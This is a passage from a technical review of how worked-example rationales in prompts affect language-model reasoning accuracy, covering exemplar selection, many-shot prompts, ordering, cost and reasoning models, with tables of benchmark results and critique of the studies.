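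$$u_{\text{dis}} = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad u_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_{a} p_a \ln p_a$$

Here pₐ is the share of samples that gave the answer a. Suppose the model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, it gives 12 nine times and 15 once. On the second, it gives each of those answers five times. Disagreement is 0.2 for both questions, but entropy is 0.33 for the first and 0.69 for the second. A person then writes rationales for the questions the model is most uncertain about. The researchers also tried asking the model how confident it was, but this didn't work because the model was overconfident.

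Reprompting, by Xu and colleagues, needs only 20 questions with their answers. The model first writes a rationale for each question without exemplars. The program then picks a question at random, puts five others with their current rationales into the prompt, and has the model write a new rationale. The new rationale replaces the old one if the answer is correct; otherwise, the program discards it 99% of the time. The program repeats this process up to 20,000 times. The final prompt uses the five exemplars that gave the best training accuracy when each was used alone.

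Keeping an occasional wrong rationale improved accuracy. On three tasks, accuracy averaged 85.6% with the standard method, 77.8% when the program discarded every wrong rationale, and 61.0% when it discarded none. Xu and colleagues suggest that wrong rationales may contain good steps that later rationales can reuse.

Across 20 tasks, Reprompting beat human-written rationales by an average of 9.4 points. Film recommendation accounted for more than a quarter of that gain. On that task, ChatGPT scored 25.6% with human-written rationales, 59.2% without exemplars and 78.4% with Reprompting. On two of five tasks, a prompt that Reprompting developed for one model scored 18 to 19 points lower on another.

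The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. ChatGPT is the model for Reprompting, and text-davinci-002 is the model for the other three.

| Method | Hand-written exemplars | Random training problems | Chosen exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | 46.9 | – | 47.9 |
| Most steps | 48.1 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Active-Prompt (disagreement), vote over 40 samples | 58.2 | 63.9 | 73.2 |
| Reprompting | 75.6 | – | 79.5 |

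The fairest test of a selection method is to compare it with random selection, because new exemplars can help even when chosen at random. Compared with random problems, choosing the problems with the most steps added 5.7 points, and choosing those the model was most uncertain about, as Active-Prompt does, added 9.3. With Codex, a stronger model, Active-Prompt's advantage over random problems was only 3.6 points.

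### Rationales filtered by their answers

Writing rationales by hand is impractical for prompts with a hundred exemplars. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues proposed having the model write them, an approach called reinforced in-context learning. The model solves training questions with known answers, and only the rationales that lead to the correct answer go into the prompt. Despite its name, the method doesn't update the model's weights.

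*From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared this filter with other ways of using 75 training problems per task. It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Exemplars | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 75, answers only | 74.2 |
| All 75, with the model's rationales, right or wrong | 74.1 |
| All 75, with rationales written after seeing the correct answer | 78.7 |
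| Only those the model solved correctly | 79.6 |

Unfiltered rationales were no better than answers alone. The filter added 5.5 points even though it left fewer exemplars in the prompt.

Wan and colleagues tested random subsets of exemplars to estimate how much each one contributed, and found that a few often accounted for much of the benefit. On a task about recognizing geometric shapes, the best 10 exemplars worked at least as well as the worst 30. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best exemplars worked almost as well as all 42. Wan and colleagues therefore developed BRIDGE, which searches for a good subset, prompts the model with it to write new rationales for all the training problems, and repeats. This raised the average to 87.1%. The search takes a lot of computation, because each round tests up to 32 subsets on a whole set of validation problems.

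Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, point out that the answer filter also keeps plausible rationales that the model wrote to justify an answer it had reached by a shortcut. Llama 3 8B scored 81.9% on GSM8K with filtered rationales and 79.0% with hand-written ones. On a date-reasoning task, however, it scored only 53.6% with filtered rationales, compared with 73.2% with hand-written ones and 70.8% with no exemplars.

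Minming Ye and colleagues propose a stricter filter. It turns each rationale into a program, replaces the values with those of similar problems, and keeps the rationale only if the program usually solves them too. For math, 52% of the rationales passed, compared with 86% under the answer filter. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, at 82.1%. Accuracy on date reasoning rose to 62.8%, still worse than using no exemplars.

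A model may benefit more from making up examples than from reading them. In *Not the Example, but the Process*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) had models invent a related problem, solve it and then solve the test question, all in response to one prompt. They also tested the models with the same invented problem and answer placed in a new prompt as an ordinary exemplar. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% on GSM8K with no example, 57.9% when it invented one and 49.1% when it only read one. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

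These scores are surprisingly low, since the older GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K with ordinary rationales. The models may have written little reasoning, or the script may have failed to read many answers. If the models wrote little reasoning, inventing a problem may have helped partly by making them write more before answering. The result may not apply to prompts that already lead a model to reason at length.

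### From 16 to 128 exemplars

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, studied prompts with up to 128 rationale exemplars. They tested four models without a separate reasoning segment (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B) and four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1). The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, several subjects from MATH, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about evidence from detective novels. For comparison, they used four sets of classification tasks with answer-only exemplars.

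Accuracy on classification tasks rose steadily with the number of examples, in line with earlier research. On reasoning tasks, adding examples gave unstable and often worse results for the models without a reasoning segment, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while the reasoning models mostly improved.

The table shows results, in percent, from a repeat of the experiment. Each figure is the mean over five random orders of the exemplars, followed by the standard deviation. The last column is for 90 exemplars on geometry and 128 on number theory.

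| Model, task and source of rationales | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry, dataset | 23.6 ± 3.6 | 22.2 ± 8.1 | 26.0 ± 6.4 | 32.8 ± 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry, its own wrong ones | 35.6 ± 0.7 | 35.9 ± 1.1 | 35.6 ± 1.6 | 36.1 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry, dataset | 58.4 ± 0.8 | 59.0 ± 0.9 | 57.7 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry, its own wrong ones | 61.1 ± 1.2 | 59.7 ± 1.0 | 60.8 ± 1.3 | 59.5 ± 0.7 |
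| Qwen3 8B, number theory, dataset | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 85.2 ± 0.5 | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 86.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory, its own | 83.6 ± 0.8 | 87.4 ± 0.7 | 91.1 ± 0.7 | 88.5 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory, dataset | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 0.8 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory, its own | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 92.2 ± 0.5 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 94.4 ± 0.6 |

The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less consistent than the summary suggests. Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, gained nine points between 16 and 90 exemplars. In the main experiment, Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 exemplars to 73.07% with 128, but it was slightly lower with 32 and 64 than with 16, so the whole gain came between 64 and 128. On DetectiveQA, its accuracy fell from 75.97% to 72.73%.

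With 128 geometry exemplars, Qwen3 14B also wrote 24% fewer tokens in its reasoning segment than with 16. Chung and colleagues infer that it had learned procedures from the exemplars and needed less deliberation. But when they turned reasoning off, accuracy with 128 exemplars fell to 65.76%.

The tables start at 16 exemplars and include no zero-shot score, so they don't show whether 128 exemplars are better than none. If Qwen3 14B could score 74% on geometry without exemplars, for instance, the first 16 would have lowered its accuracy and the other 112 would only have restored it. This is plausible because Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars no longer improved on zero-shot chain-of-thought for strong models on GSM8K. Some of the gain could also come from answer format, since the script required an exact match with the reference answer.

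In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) tested whether more exemplars help strong models on academic questions. GPT-4.1 was less accurate with 250 to 400 rationale exemplars than with a few on GSM8K, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, partly because it made more format errors. It improved by more than a point on eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Honda and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 had already learned the academic material, whereas the BIG-Bench tasks have their own patterns, which it could learn from exemplars.

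### Similar questions can need different solutions

Choosing the exemplars most similar to each test question works well for classification. Chung and colleagues tested this method on reasoning, ranking the training questions by the similarity of their embeddings to the test question. On average across five models, the most similar exemplars did better than the least similar ones for sorting bank customers' requests, but worse than both the least similar ones and the original unsorted set for geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA.

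One of their examples shows how a similar question can mislead. In the test problem, a right triangle has short sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees. The task is to find the longer of the two parts of that side, which is 64. The retrieved problem also describes right triangles in a diagram, but all of them have a 60-degree angle, so its solution halves a length twice, which doesn't work for the test problem.

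Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues had blamed the harm from similar exemplars on errors in the model-written rationales. With correct rationales from the training data, retrieving similar exemplars scored 48.0% on GSM8K, compared with 47.6% for random choice, and 39.7% on AQuA, compared with 36.2%. Chung and colleagues used the datasets' own rationales, so copied errors are unlikely to explain their result. Putting the most similar exemplar first, furthest from the test question, may have contributed. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that similar retrieved reasoning traces can also harm reasoning models when only a few are included.

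### The model's own rationales

Chung and colleagues also had each model write ten solutions to every training problem and used these as exemplars. In the table of repeated runs, a model's own solutions always did at least slightly better on average than the dataset's, even when all the model's answers were wrong. Switching to its own wrong solutions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score with 16 exemplars from 23.6% to 35.6% and made its results vary much less from one exemplar order to another.

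The researchers say this is because a model understands reasoning in its own style more easily. Another reason may be that its own solutions keep to a format that the script can read, which would also explain the smaller variation. Although the wrong solutions did better than human-written ones, correctness can still help. Wan and colleagues found that, among a model's own rationales, keeping only those with correct answers improved performance. The wrong solutions also still led to the answers they stated, whereas accuracy fell sharply in the earlier experiment that separated rationales from their answers.

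Rationales from a stronger model gave mixed results. With 16 exemplars on number theory, Qwen3 8B scored 86.3% using Qwen3 14B's rationales and 83.6% using its own. With 128, it scored 81.2% using the larger model's and 88.5% using its own. Chung and colleagues say a model's own rationales help less as the model gets stronger, but in the table Qwen3 14B gains more from its own than Qwen3 8B does.

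To test whether models learn from the steps in the exemplars, the researchers replaced every rationale in the geometry exemplars with the one from the first exemplar. They kept the questions and answers the same, so almost every question came with the rationale for a different problem.

| Model and rationales | 16 exemplars | 128 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, correct | 57.62 | 67.01 |
| Qwen3 8B, all the same | 57.62 | 65.76 |
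| Qwen3 14B, correct | 66.17 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3 14B, all the same | 67.01 | 70.56 |

Chung and colleagues call the lower scores with 128 exemplars direct evidence that models absorb procedures from the exemplars. But the effect is small, since the percentages fit a test set of 479 problems, which makes the differences only 6 and 12 problems. When all the rationales were the same, Qwen3 8B kept 87% of its gain from the extra exemplars, and Qwen3 14B kept about half. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than matching each question with its own steps, such as the questions and answers themselves.

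### Putting exemplars in order

In classification, the order of the exemplars matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues report the opposite for reasoning tasks, where the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders of each set increased with the number of exemplars. Their repeat of the experiment only partly supports this. Qwen2.5 14B's standard deviation with the dataset's rationales rose from 0.8 to 1.6, but Qwen3 14B's stayed below 1. A standard deviation from five runs is also very uncertain.

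They suggest that a good order moves smoothly from one kind of problem to the next. To measure this, they embed each whole exemplar, with its question, rationale and answer, as a point eᵢ. The exemplars in order then form a path, and the turning angle at each point between the two ends is

$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}, \qquad \Theta = \sum_{i=2}^{n-1}\theta_i$$

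The total Θ is the curvature of the order. A straight path has a curvature of zero, and a complete reversal adds 180 degrees.

This example uses two dimensions, although real embeddings have thousands. Suppose three exemplars are at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1). In the order A, B, C, the path moves by (1, 0) and then by (0, 1). The dot product of these moves is 0, so the angle between them is 90 degrees. In the order A, C, B, the moves are (1, 1) and (0, −1). Their dot product is −1 and their lengths are √2 and 1, so the cosine is −1/√2 and the angle is 135 degrees. The order B, A, C also gives 135 degrees, so A, B, C is the smoothest.

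The order C, B, A has the same curvature as A, B, C, so curvature can't distinguish an easy-to-hard order from a hard-to-easy one. Chung and colleagues nevertheless compare a smooth order to a textbook that builds up from basic ideas.

Among random orders of 128 exemplars, those with lower curvature tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.547 between curvature and accuracy across three math subjects. The researchers then developed a method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, that looks for a smooth order. Trying all orders is impossible, so the method treats the task like planning a short route through a set of cities. The cost of going from exemplar i to exemplar j is

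$$D(i,j) = \delta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij}$$

where δ is the distance between them, scaled so that the largest is about 1, and γ estimates how sharply the path would turn. To estimate the turn, the method takes the exemplar nearest the midpoint between i and j and measures the angle for going from i to j and then to that exemplar. It builds a route by repeatedly moving to the cheapest next exemplar, improves it by reversing sections, and cuts the loop at its longest link. This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor for 128 exemplars.

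The table compares accuracy in the original order with accuracy in the smooth order, in percent.

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 → 81.2 | 74.7 → 78.1 | 75.4 → 80.8 | 75.8 → 76.0 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 → 89.3 | 91.1 → 92.6 | 88.6 → 92.0 | 91.5 → 91.9 |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.5 → 80.5 | 82.5 → 83.1 | 83.8 → 85.1 | 85.7 → 88.3 |
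| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2 → 65.6 | 65.8 → 68.3 | 65.1 → 68.9 | 73.1 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7 → 85.6 | 88.0 → 87.9 | 86.3 → 87.8 | 90.9 → 90.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, DetectiveQA | 76.0 → 76.6 | 74.0 → 75.3 | 70.8 → 73.4 | 72.7 → 75.3 |

The smooth order did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and the average gain across all 24 was 1.6 points. The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 exemplars, but the gain almost disappeared with 128. Qwen3 14B gained nothing overall on number theory. The DetectiveQA percentages are consistent with a test set of only 154 questions, so a gain of 2.6 points is four more correct answers.

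A controlled comparison gives stronger evidence that smoothness matters. Chung and colleagues reordered the same exemplars so that neighbours stayed close together but the path turned as sharply as possible. The smooth order beat this sharp order in all 16 comparisons on geometry and number theory, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. Some of that difference arises because the sharp order is unusually bad. With 16 exemplars on number theory, Qwen3 14B scored 79.3% in the sharp order, 85.4% in the smooth order and 86.7% in the original order.

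### What a long prompt costs

A geometry example with its reasoning is about 30 times as long as an example for sorting bank requests. Chung and colleagues had to extend the Qwen models' context windows to up to 131,000 tokens. Honda and colleagues measured the cost for GPT-4.1 on 100 true-or-false logic problems, using prices from May 2025. The service stored the repeated part of the prompt and charged less for it.

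| | 8 exemplars | 150 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per question | 1,277 | 23,921 |
| Output tokens per question | 153 | 144 |
| Input cost for the test | $0.064 | $1.196 |
| Time for the test | 158 seconds | 288 seconds |

Shorter reasoning offsets only part of this cost. Suppose a geometry exemplar takes 400 tokens and a reasoning trace takes 4,000. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars then adds 44,800 input tokens. If the trace becomes 24% shorter, as it did for Qwen3 14B, this saves 960 output tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the saving is worth 3,840 input tokens. Even if storing the prompt cuts the price of the extra input by three quarters, that input costs about three times what the shorter reasoning saves.

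Replacing most of the exemplars with a summary can make the prompt much shorter. Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read all the exemplars once and write a "cheat sheet" of the points that were difficult for it. Each test prompt then contained the cheat sheet and two exemplars to show the format. On the eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, average accuracy was 87.1% with 8 exemplars, 91.0% with 100 or 150, and 90.0% with the cheat sheet. The prompts averaged 42,461 tokens with all the exemplars and 2,036 with the cheat sheet. The researchers had picked these tasks because more exemplars helped on them, so the four-point gain from adding exemplars is not typical. They recommend checking on a small sample whether a long prompt helps before using one.

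## Examples with reasoning in models trained to reason

An exemplar with a rationale makes an older model write steps, and may also show it how to solve the problem or present the answer. A model that writes steps anyway can benefit only from being shown how to solve the problem or present the answer. The relevant measure is therefore the difference in performance between few-shot and zero-shot chain-of-thought, or S′_R − S′₀ in the notation used earlier. For recent instruction-tuned models, this difference is usually close to zero or negative. For reasoning models, some researchers report large losses and others large gains, and much of the conflict comes from how they set up their prompts.

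### Recent models on GSM8K and MATH

Cheng and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from three recent open families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They also tested Ministral 8B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B. All were instruction-tuned, and none was a reasoning model. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison isolates what the exemplars add to that instruction.

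The researchers first had to deal with a scoring error. Two common evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in a GSM8K output as the answer. Without exemplars, models boxed their answers as instructed but sometimes mentioned another number afterwards. In one case the box contained the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12. With Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars, the models wrote their answers in a form the programs could read more reliably, so the apparent improvement in reasoning came mainly from better answer extraction.

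When the script read the number in the box instead, zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot scores. But in this first comparison, the researchers corrected only the zero-shot scores. Any few-shot answers that the old rule misread still counted as wrong, which would exaggerate the zero-shot advantage. The later comparisons use the corrected rule for every prompt.

They also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx" and scored the outputs by the old, faulty rule. Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, fell further when they also masked the rationales, and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level when they masked the closing phrase "So the answer is" as well. Keeping only that phrase still improved accuracy. This fits the view that exemplars mainly teach the answer format, although scoring by the faulty rule can't separate format errors from reasoning errors.

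Using correct scoring, the researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars from the training data, including choosing at random, by similarity to the test question, and by solution length, as Fu and colleagues did in preferring long solutions. Strong models mostly did as well or better with no exemplars. When the researchers varied the number of exemplars, choosing long solutions occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt on GSM8K by about 0.2 points, or two or three of the 1,319 problems. On MATH, nearly every set of exemplars lowered accuracy.

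Exemplars clearly improved Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without exemplars although it is much smaller than the two older 7B models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that they no longer need any in the prompt.

To test whether the standard exemplars were too easy, the researchers gave three Qwen2.5 models solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family. These solutions usually worked better than the standard exemplars, and with six from Qwen2.5-Max, the 72-billion-weight model beat its zero-shot score on MATH. But the improvements over zero-shot prompting were small and inconsistent, and the models did not start checking their own work as R1 does.

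### Do models ignore the exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars, partly because damaging the rationales had little effect. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word, while leaving the exemplar questions and the instruction intact. In most cases accuracy hardly fell, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. These results show that the models can do without the content of the rationales, but the models may still have used the exemplars' questions and layout, which were left in place.

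The other evidence is a set of attention maps, which show how much each generated token draws on each earlier token. For one GSM8K question and one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the generated tokens drew little on the exemplars. An appendix adds averages over the heads in every layer, but only for the same model. Such low attention is weak evidence, because the tokens of the test question come after the exemplars and can absorb information from them, which the generated tokens can then get from the question. Small amounts of attention to hundreds of exemplar tokens can also add up.

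The paper's own error counts are evidence against the claim. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got the same 91 questions wrong with and without eight exemplars, another 92 wrong only without them, and another 91 wrong only with them. Total accuracy was therefore almost identical, but adding exemplars changed whether the model was right on 183 questions, or 14% of the test. The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these changes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the exemplars changed what the model did.

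Those changes may have had little to do with the exemplars' meaning. A long irrelevant text might alter just as many answers, since a slightly different first step can change the rest of a solution. Comparing the errors made with intact and scrambled rationales would help show whether the meaning mattered.

The finding of "no difference" could miss a real gain or loss of up to about two percentage points on GSM8K for this model. If each of the 183 changed answers were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net difference would have a standard error of √183, or about 13.5 questions, which is about one percentage point.

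### Exemplars in place of the instruction

Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) found a larger loss in *TEMPER*, a study mainly of whether emotional wording makes models worse at reasoning. They compared few-shot with zero-shot chain-of-thought on the original, neutral problems, using 12 open instruction-tuned models. The few-shot prompts had eight exemplars for GSM8K and four each for MultiArith and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

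Adding exemplars lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 80.9% to 74.9%, and all 12 models did worse. The average fell from 93.0% to 88.8% on MultiArith but only from 85.5% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, where Mistral 7B gained 11 points. Dokme and colleagues think simple exemplars constrain how the models reason.

Their few-shot prompt also left out the instruction to solve the problem step by step, so they tested exemplars against an instruction rather than comparing prompts that differed only in their exemplars. This may explain why Llama 3.2 1B dropped from 34.0% to 19.5% on GSM8K here but improved with exemplars in Cheng and colleagues' tests, which kept the instruction. Some losses also look more like format problems than weak arithmetic. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, fell from 98.3% to 85.3% on the easy MultiArith problems but only from 95.5% to 92.0% on the harder GSM8K ones.

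### Reasoning traces as exemplars

Short hand-written rationales may be a poor match for a reasoning model. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports a test with far more detailed exemplars, taken from 114,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. For each test question, the researchers put the problems with the most similar embeddings in the prompt, along with their traces. They tested three Qwen3 models and two "distilled" models, smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. The test questions came from the 2025 AIME competition and the science test GPQA Diamond.

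Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and fell further as the number of exemplars rose from one to three. On AIME, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1% to 5% with one exemplar and 4% to 8% with three. Even the distilled model with 32 billion weights got worse, although its training data had been in the same style as the exemplars. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that exemplars work like a little extra training, since more training on familiar data shouldn't lower accuracy this much.

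The researchers describe two kinds of failure. In one, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps that don't apply. In their example, the test problem is about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The exemplar uses the same digits to make two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model concluded that the digits in the odd and even positions of its own number must each add up to 18.

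This is a poor example because the conclusion is correct. The digits add up to 36. For a number divisible by 11, the two sums of alternating digits must differ by a multiple of 11. Their total is even, so their difference must also be even, which means it is either 0 or at least 22. A difference of 22 or more would need four different digits that add up to 7 or less, but the smallest four add up to 10. Both sums are therefore 18. At most, the model left out this argument or the requirement that the last digit also be even.

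In the other failure, the model did not transfer a useful method from the exemplar. The exemplar, about seating people, lists all the adjacent pairs of places and excludes those that break the rule. The test problem has a row of 16 chairs and forbids choosing a chair if both of its neighbours are also chosen. A similar list would have shown which groups of three to exclude. The model made no list and applied a stricter rule than required, that no two chosen chairs may be adjacent.

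Removing the exemplars before the model answers recovers some of the loss. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the exemplars D influence both the rationale r and the answer y. The researchers had the model write its trace with one exemplar in the prompt, then deleted the exemplar and asked for an answer from the question and the trace:

$$p(r \mid x,D)\; p(y \mid x,r)$$

Accuracy was higher than when the exemplar was present throughout, but lower than with no exemplar. The exemplar must therefore have harmed both the reasoning trace and the final answer.

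### Turning an exemplar into advice

The same researchers developed a repair called Insight-to-Solve, which never asks the model to solve the new problem with the exemplar's trace in view. Suppose the exemplar has question x₁ and trace r₁. The model first writes a comparison c of the two questions. It then reads c with the trace and writes an analysis a of which techniques should carry over. Finally, it uses the analysis to write its own trace r, and answers from the question and that trace:

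$$c \sim p(c \mid x,x_1),\quad a \sim p(a \mid c,r_1),\quad r \sim p(r \mid x,a),\quad y \sim p(y \mid x,r)$$

A longer version, Insight-to-Solve+, adds rounds in which the model suggests corrections to its trace, reviews the suggestions and applies the best one. The table compares both versions with methods that use no exemplars. In self-refinement, the model criticizes and revises its own solution. Voting takes the most common answer from 3 or 32 separate attempts. All figures are percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

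| Model and test | Question only | Self-refinement | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | Insight-to-Solve+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B, AIME | 42.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-distilled 14B, AIME | 50.0 | 56.7 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| R1-distilled 7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 54.1 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
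| R1-distilled 14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

In every row, the basic version of Insight-to-Solve beats asking the question once, so a model can read a similar solution without losing accuracy. The exemplar may not be the source of the gain, because Insight-to-Solve also gives the model more chances to reason about the problem. Self-refinement, which uses no exemplar, beats the basic version on GPQA for all three models, and voting over 32 attempts beats the longer version in four of the six rows. A fairer test of the exemplar would have the model write the same kind of analysis without one.

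The figures for the longer version also somewhat overstate its accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy after one, two and three rounds of refinement, and the last column shows the best of the three. For Qwen3 1.7B on AIME, the best result came after one round, but a second round lowered accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the basic method.

Insight-to-Solve also raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34.0% to 48.0%. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so it had more to gain from any procedure that made it write more. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, improved by 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 2.7 points is less than one extra problem solved per run.

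### When one exemplar helped

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite result for many models of the same kind. The researchers tested five R1-distilled models and two other open reasoning models, Marco-o1 and OpenO1, on six math tests. The exemplars were ordinary short solutions, including some of Wei and colleagues' originals. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and the 2024 AIME competition.

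| Model | GSM8K, no exemplars | GSM8K, five exemplars | AIME, no exemplars | AIME, five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 5.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 35.7 | 81.1 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 78.2 | 69.1 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 82.9 | 89.8 | 6.7 | 33.0 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 82.7 | 83.2 | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| Marco-o1 7B | 52.4 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
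| OpenO1 8B | 74.9 | 71.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A single exemplar worked better still on AIME. The distilled models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 13.3%, 23.3%, 36.7% and 56.7% with one exemplar, and 3.3%, 10.0%, 26.7% and 40.0% with two. One exemplar was the best number, or tied for best, for each of these models. But each problem is worth 3.3 points and each score comes from one greedy run, so the smaller differences between one, two and four exemplars may be chance.

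The scores without exemplars are surprisingly low. A 32B reasoning model solved only 10% of the AIME problems. The distilled 7B model solved 6.7% of the 2024 problems here, but it solved 42% of the 2025 problems in *From Harm to Help*, also without exemplars. That difference is too large to be explained by the change in exam year.

The likely cause is the prompt, which for most of the models was just "Question:", the problem and "Answer:". This format may not have triggered the kind of reasoning that the models learned in training. On MATH, many outputs contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, the models wrote too much instead. The 32B model averaged 414 "reflections" per problem, which are phrases such as "Wait" that introduce a check. The 1.5B model averaged 838, or at least one for every 39 tokens, given the limit of 32,768 tokens. Greedy decoding had probably trapped the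 models in loops.

With five exemplars, the 32B model's reflections fell from 414 to fewer than 3 per problem and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. The researchers take this as evidence that exemplars prevent overthinking. The exemplars may instead have made up for a bad prompt by giving the model a short, stable pattern to follow. On MATH, correct outputs from prompts with exemplars clustered at around 100 tokens, the length of an ordinary rationale and far shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

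The 8B model's results support this explanation. The model is based on Llama, so the researchers replaced "Question:" and "Answer:" with "User:" and "Assistant:", as in a chat. Only this model had a respectable AIME score without exemplars, and five exemplars lowered that score by 13 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the score from 36.7% to 3.3%.

### Reconciling the results

Differences in the models' scores without exemplars account for most of the disagreement. If the prompt leaves a model looping or barely reasoning, almost any worked example can improve its performance, whereas a model that already reasons well has little to gain and can lose its own approach. Even with its single exemplar, the distilled 14B model reached only 36.7% on the 2024 problems, while in *From Harm to Help* it scored 50.0% on the 2025 problems with the question alone.

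The exemplars were also very different. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* used short, general solutions, whereas *From Harm to Help* used long traces for problems that resembled the test question. A similar problem gives the model more to copy, and a long trace fills the prompt with false starts and intermediate results from another problem. The main experiment doesn't show which of these does more harm, because it varied only the number of exemplars. Similarity alone can hurt, since Chung and colleagues found that the most similar exemplars gave worse results on reasoning tasks than the least similar ones.

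Chung and colleagues also found that reasoning models mostly improved between 16 and 128 exemplars, which seems to conflict with losses that grow from one exemplar to three. Both could be true if accuracy first falls and then recovers as exemplars are added. But Chung and colleagues give no zero-shot score, so it is unclear whether accuracy ever rises above its zero-shot level.

Model size explains less, since the 32B distilled model lost accuracy with retrieved traces but gained a great deal from short exemplars. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, too, a model's size mattered less than how recently it was trained.

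### The bare instruction

If a reasoning model needs no exemplars, it may not need an instruction to reason either. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Think step by step" with a request to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. Each prompt was run 25 times on every one of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

The instruction to think step by step raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made these reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to respond, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds. The small gains may overstate the instruction's usefulness, because the prompt used for comparison discouraged thinking. Without that, a reasoning model would presumably need the instruction even less. In Dokme and colleagues' tests, asking o3 for a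 step-by-step solution raised its GSM8K accuracy from 97.0% to 97.5%, a difference of two problems out of 400.

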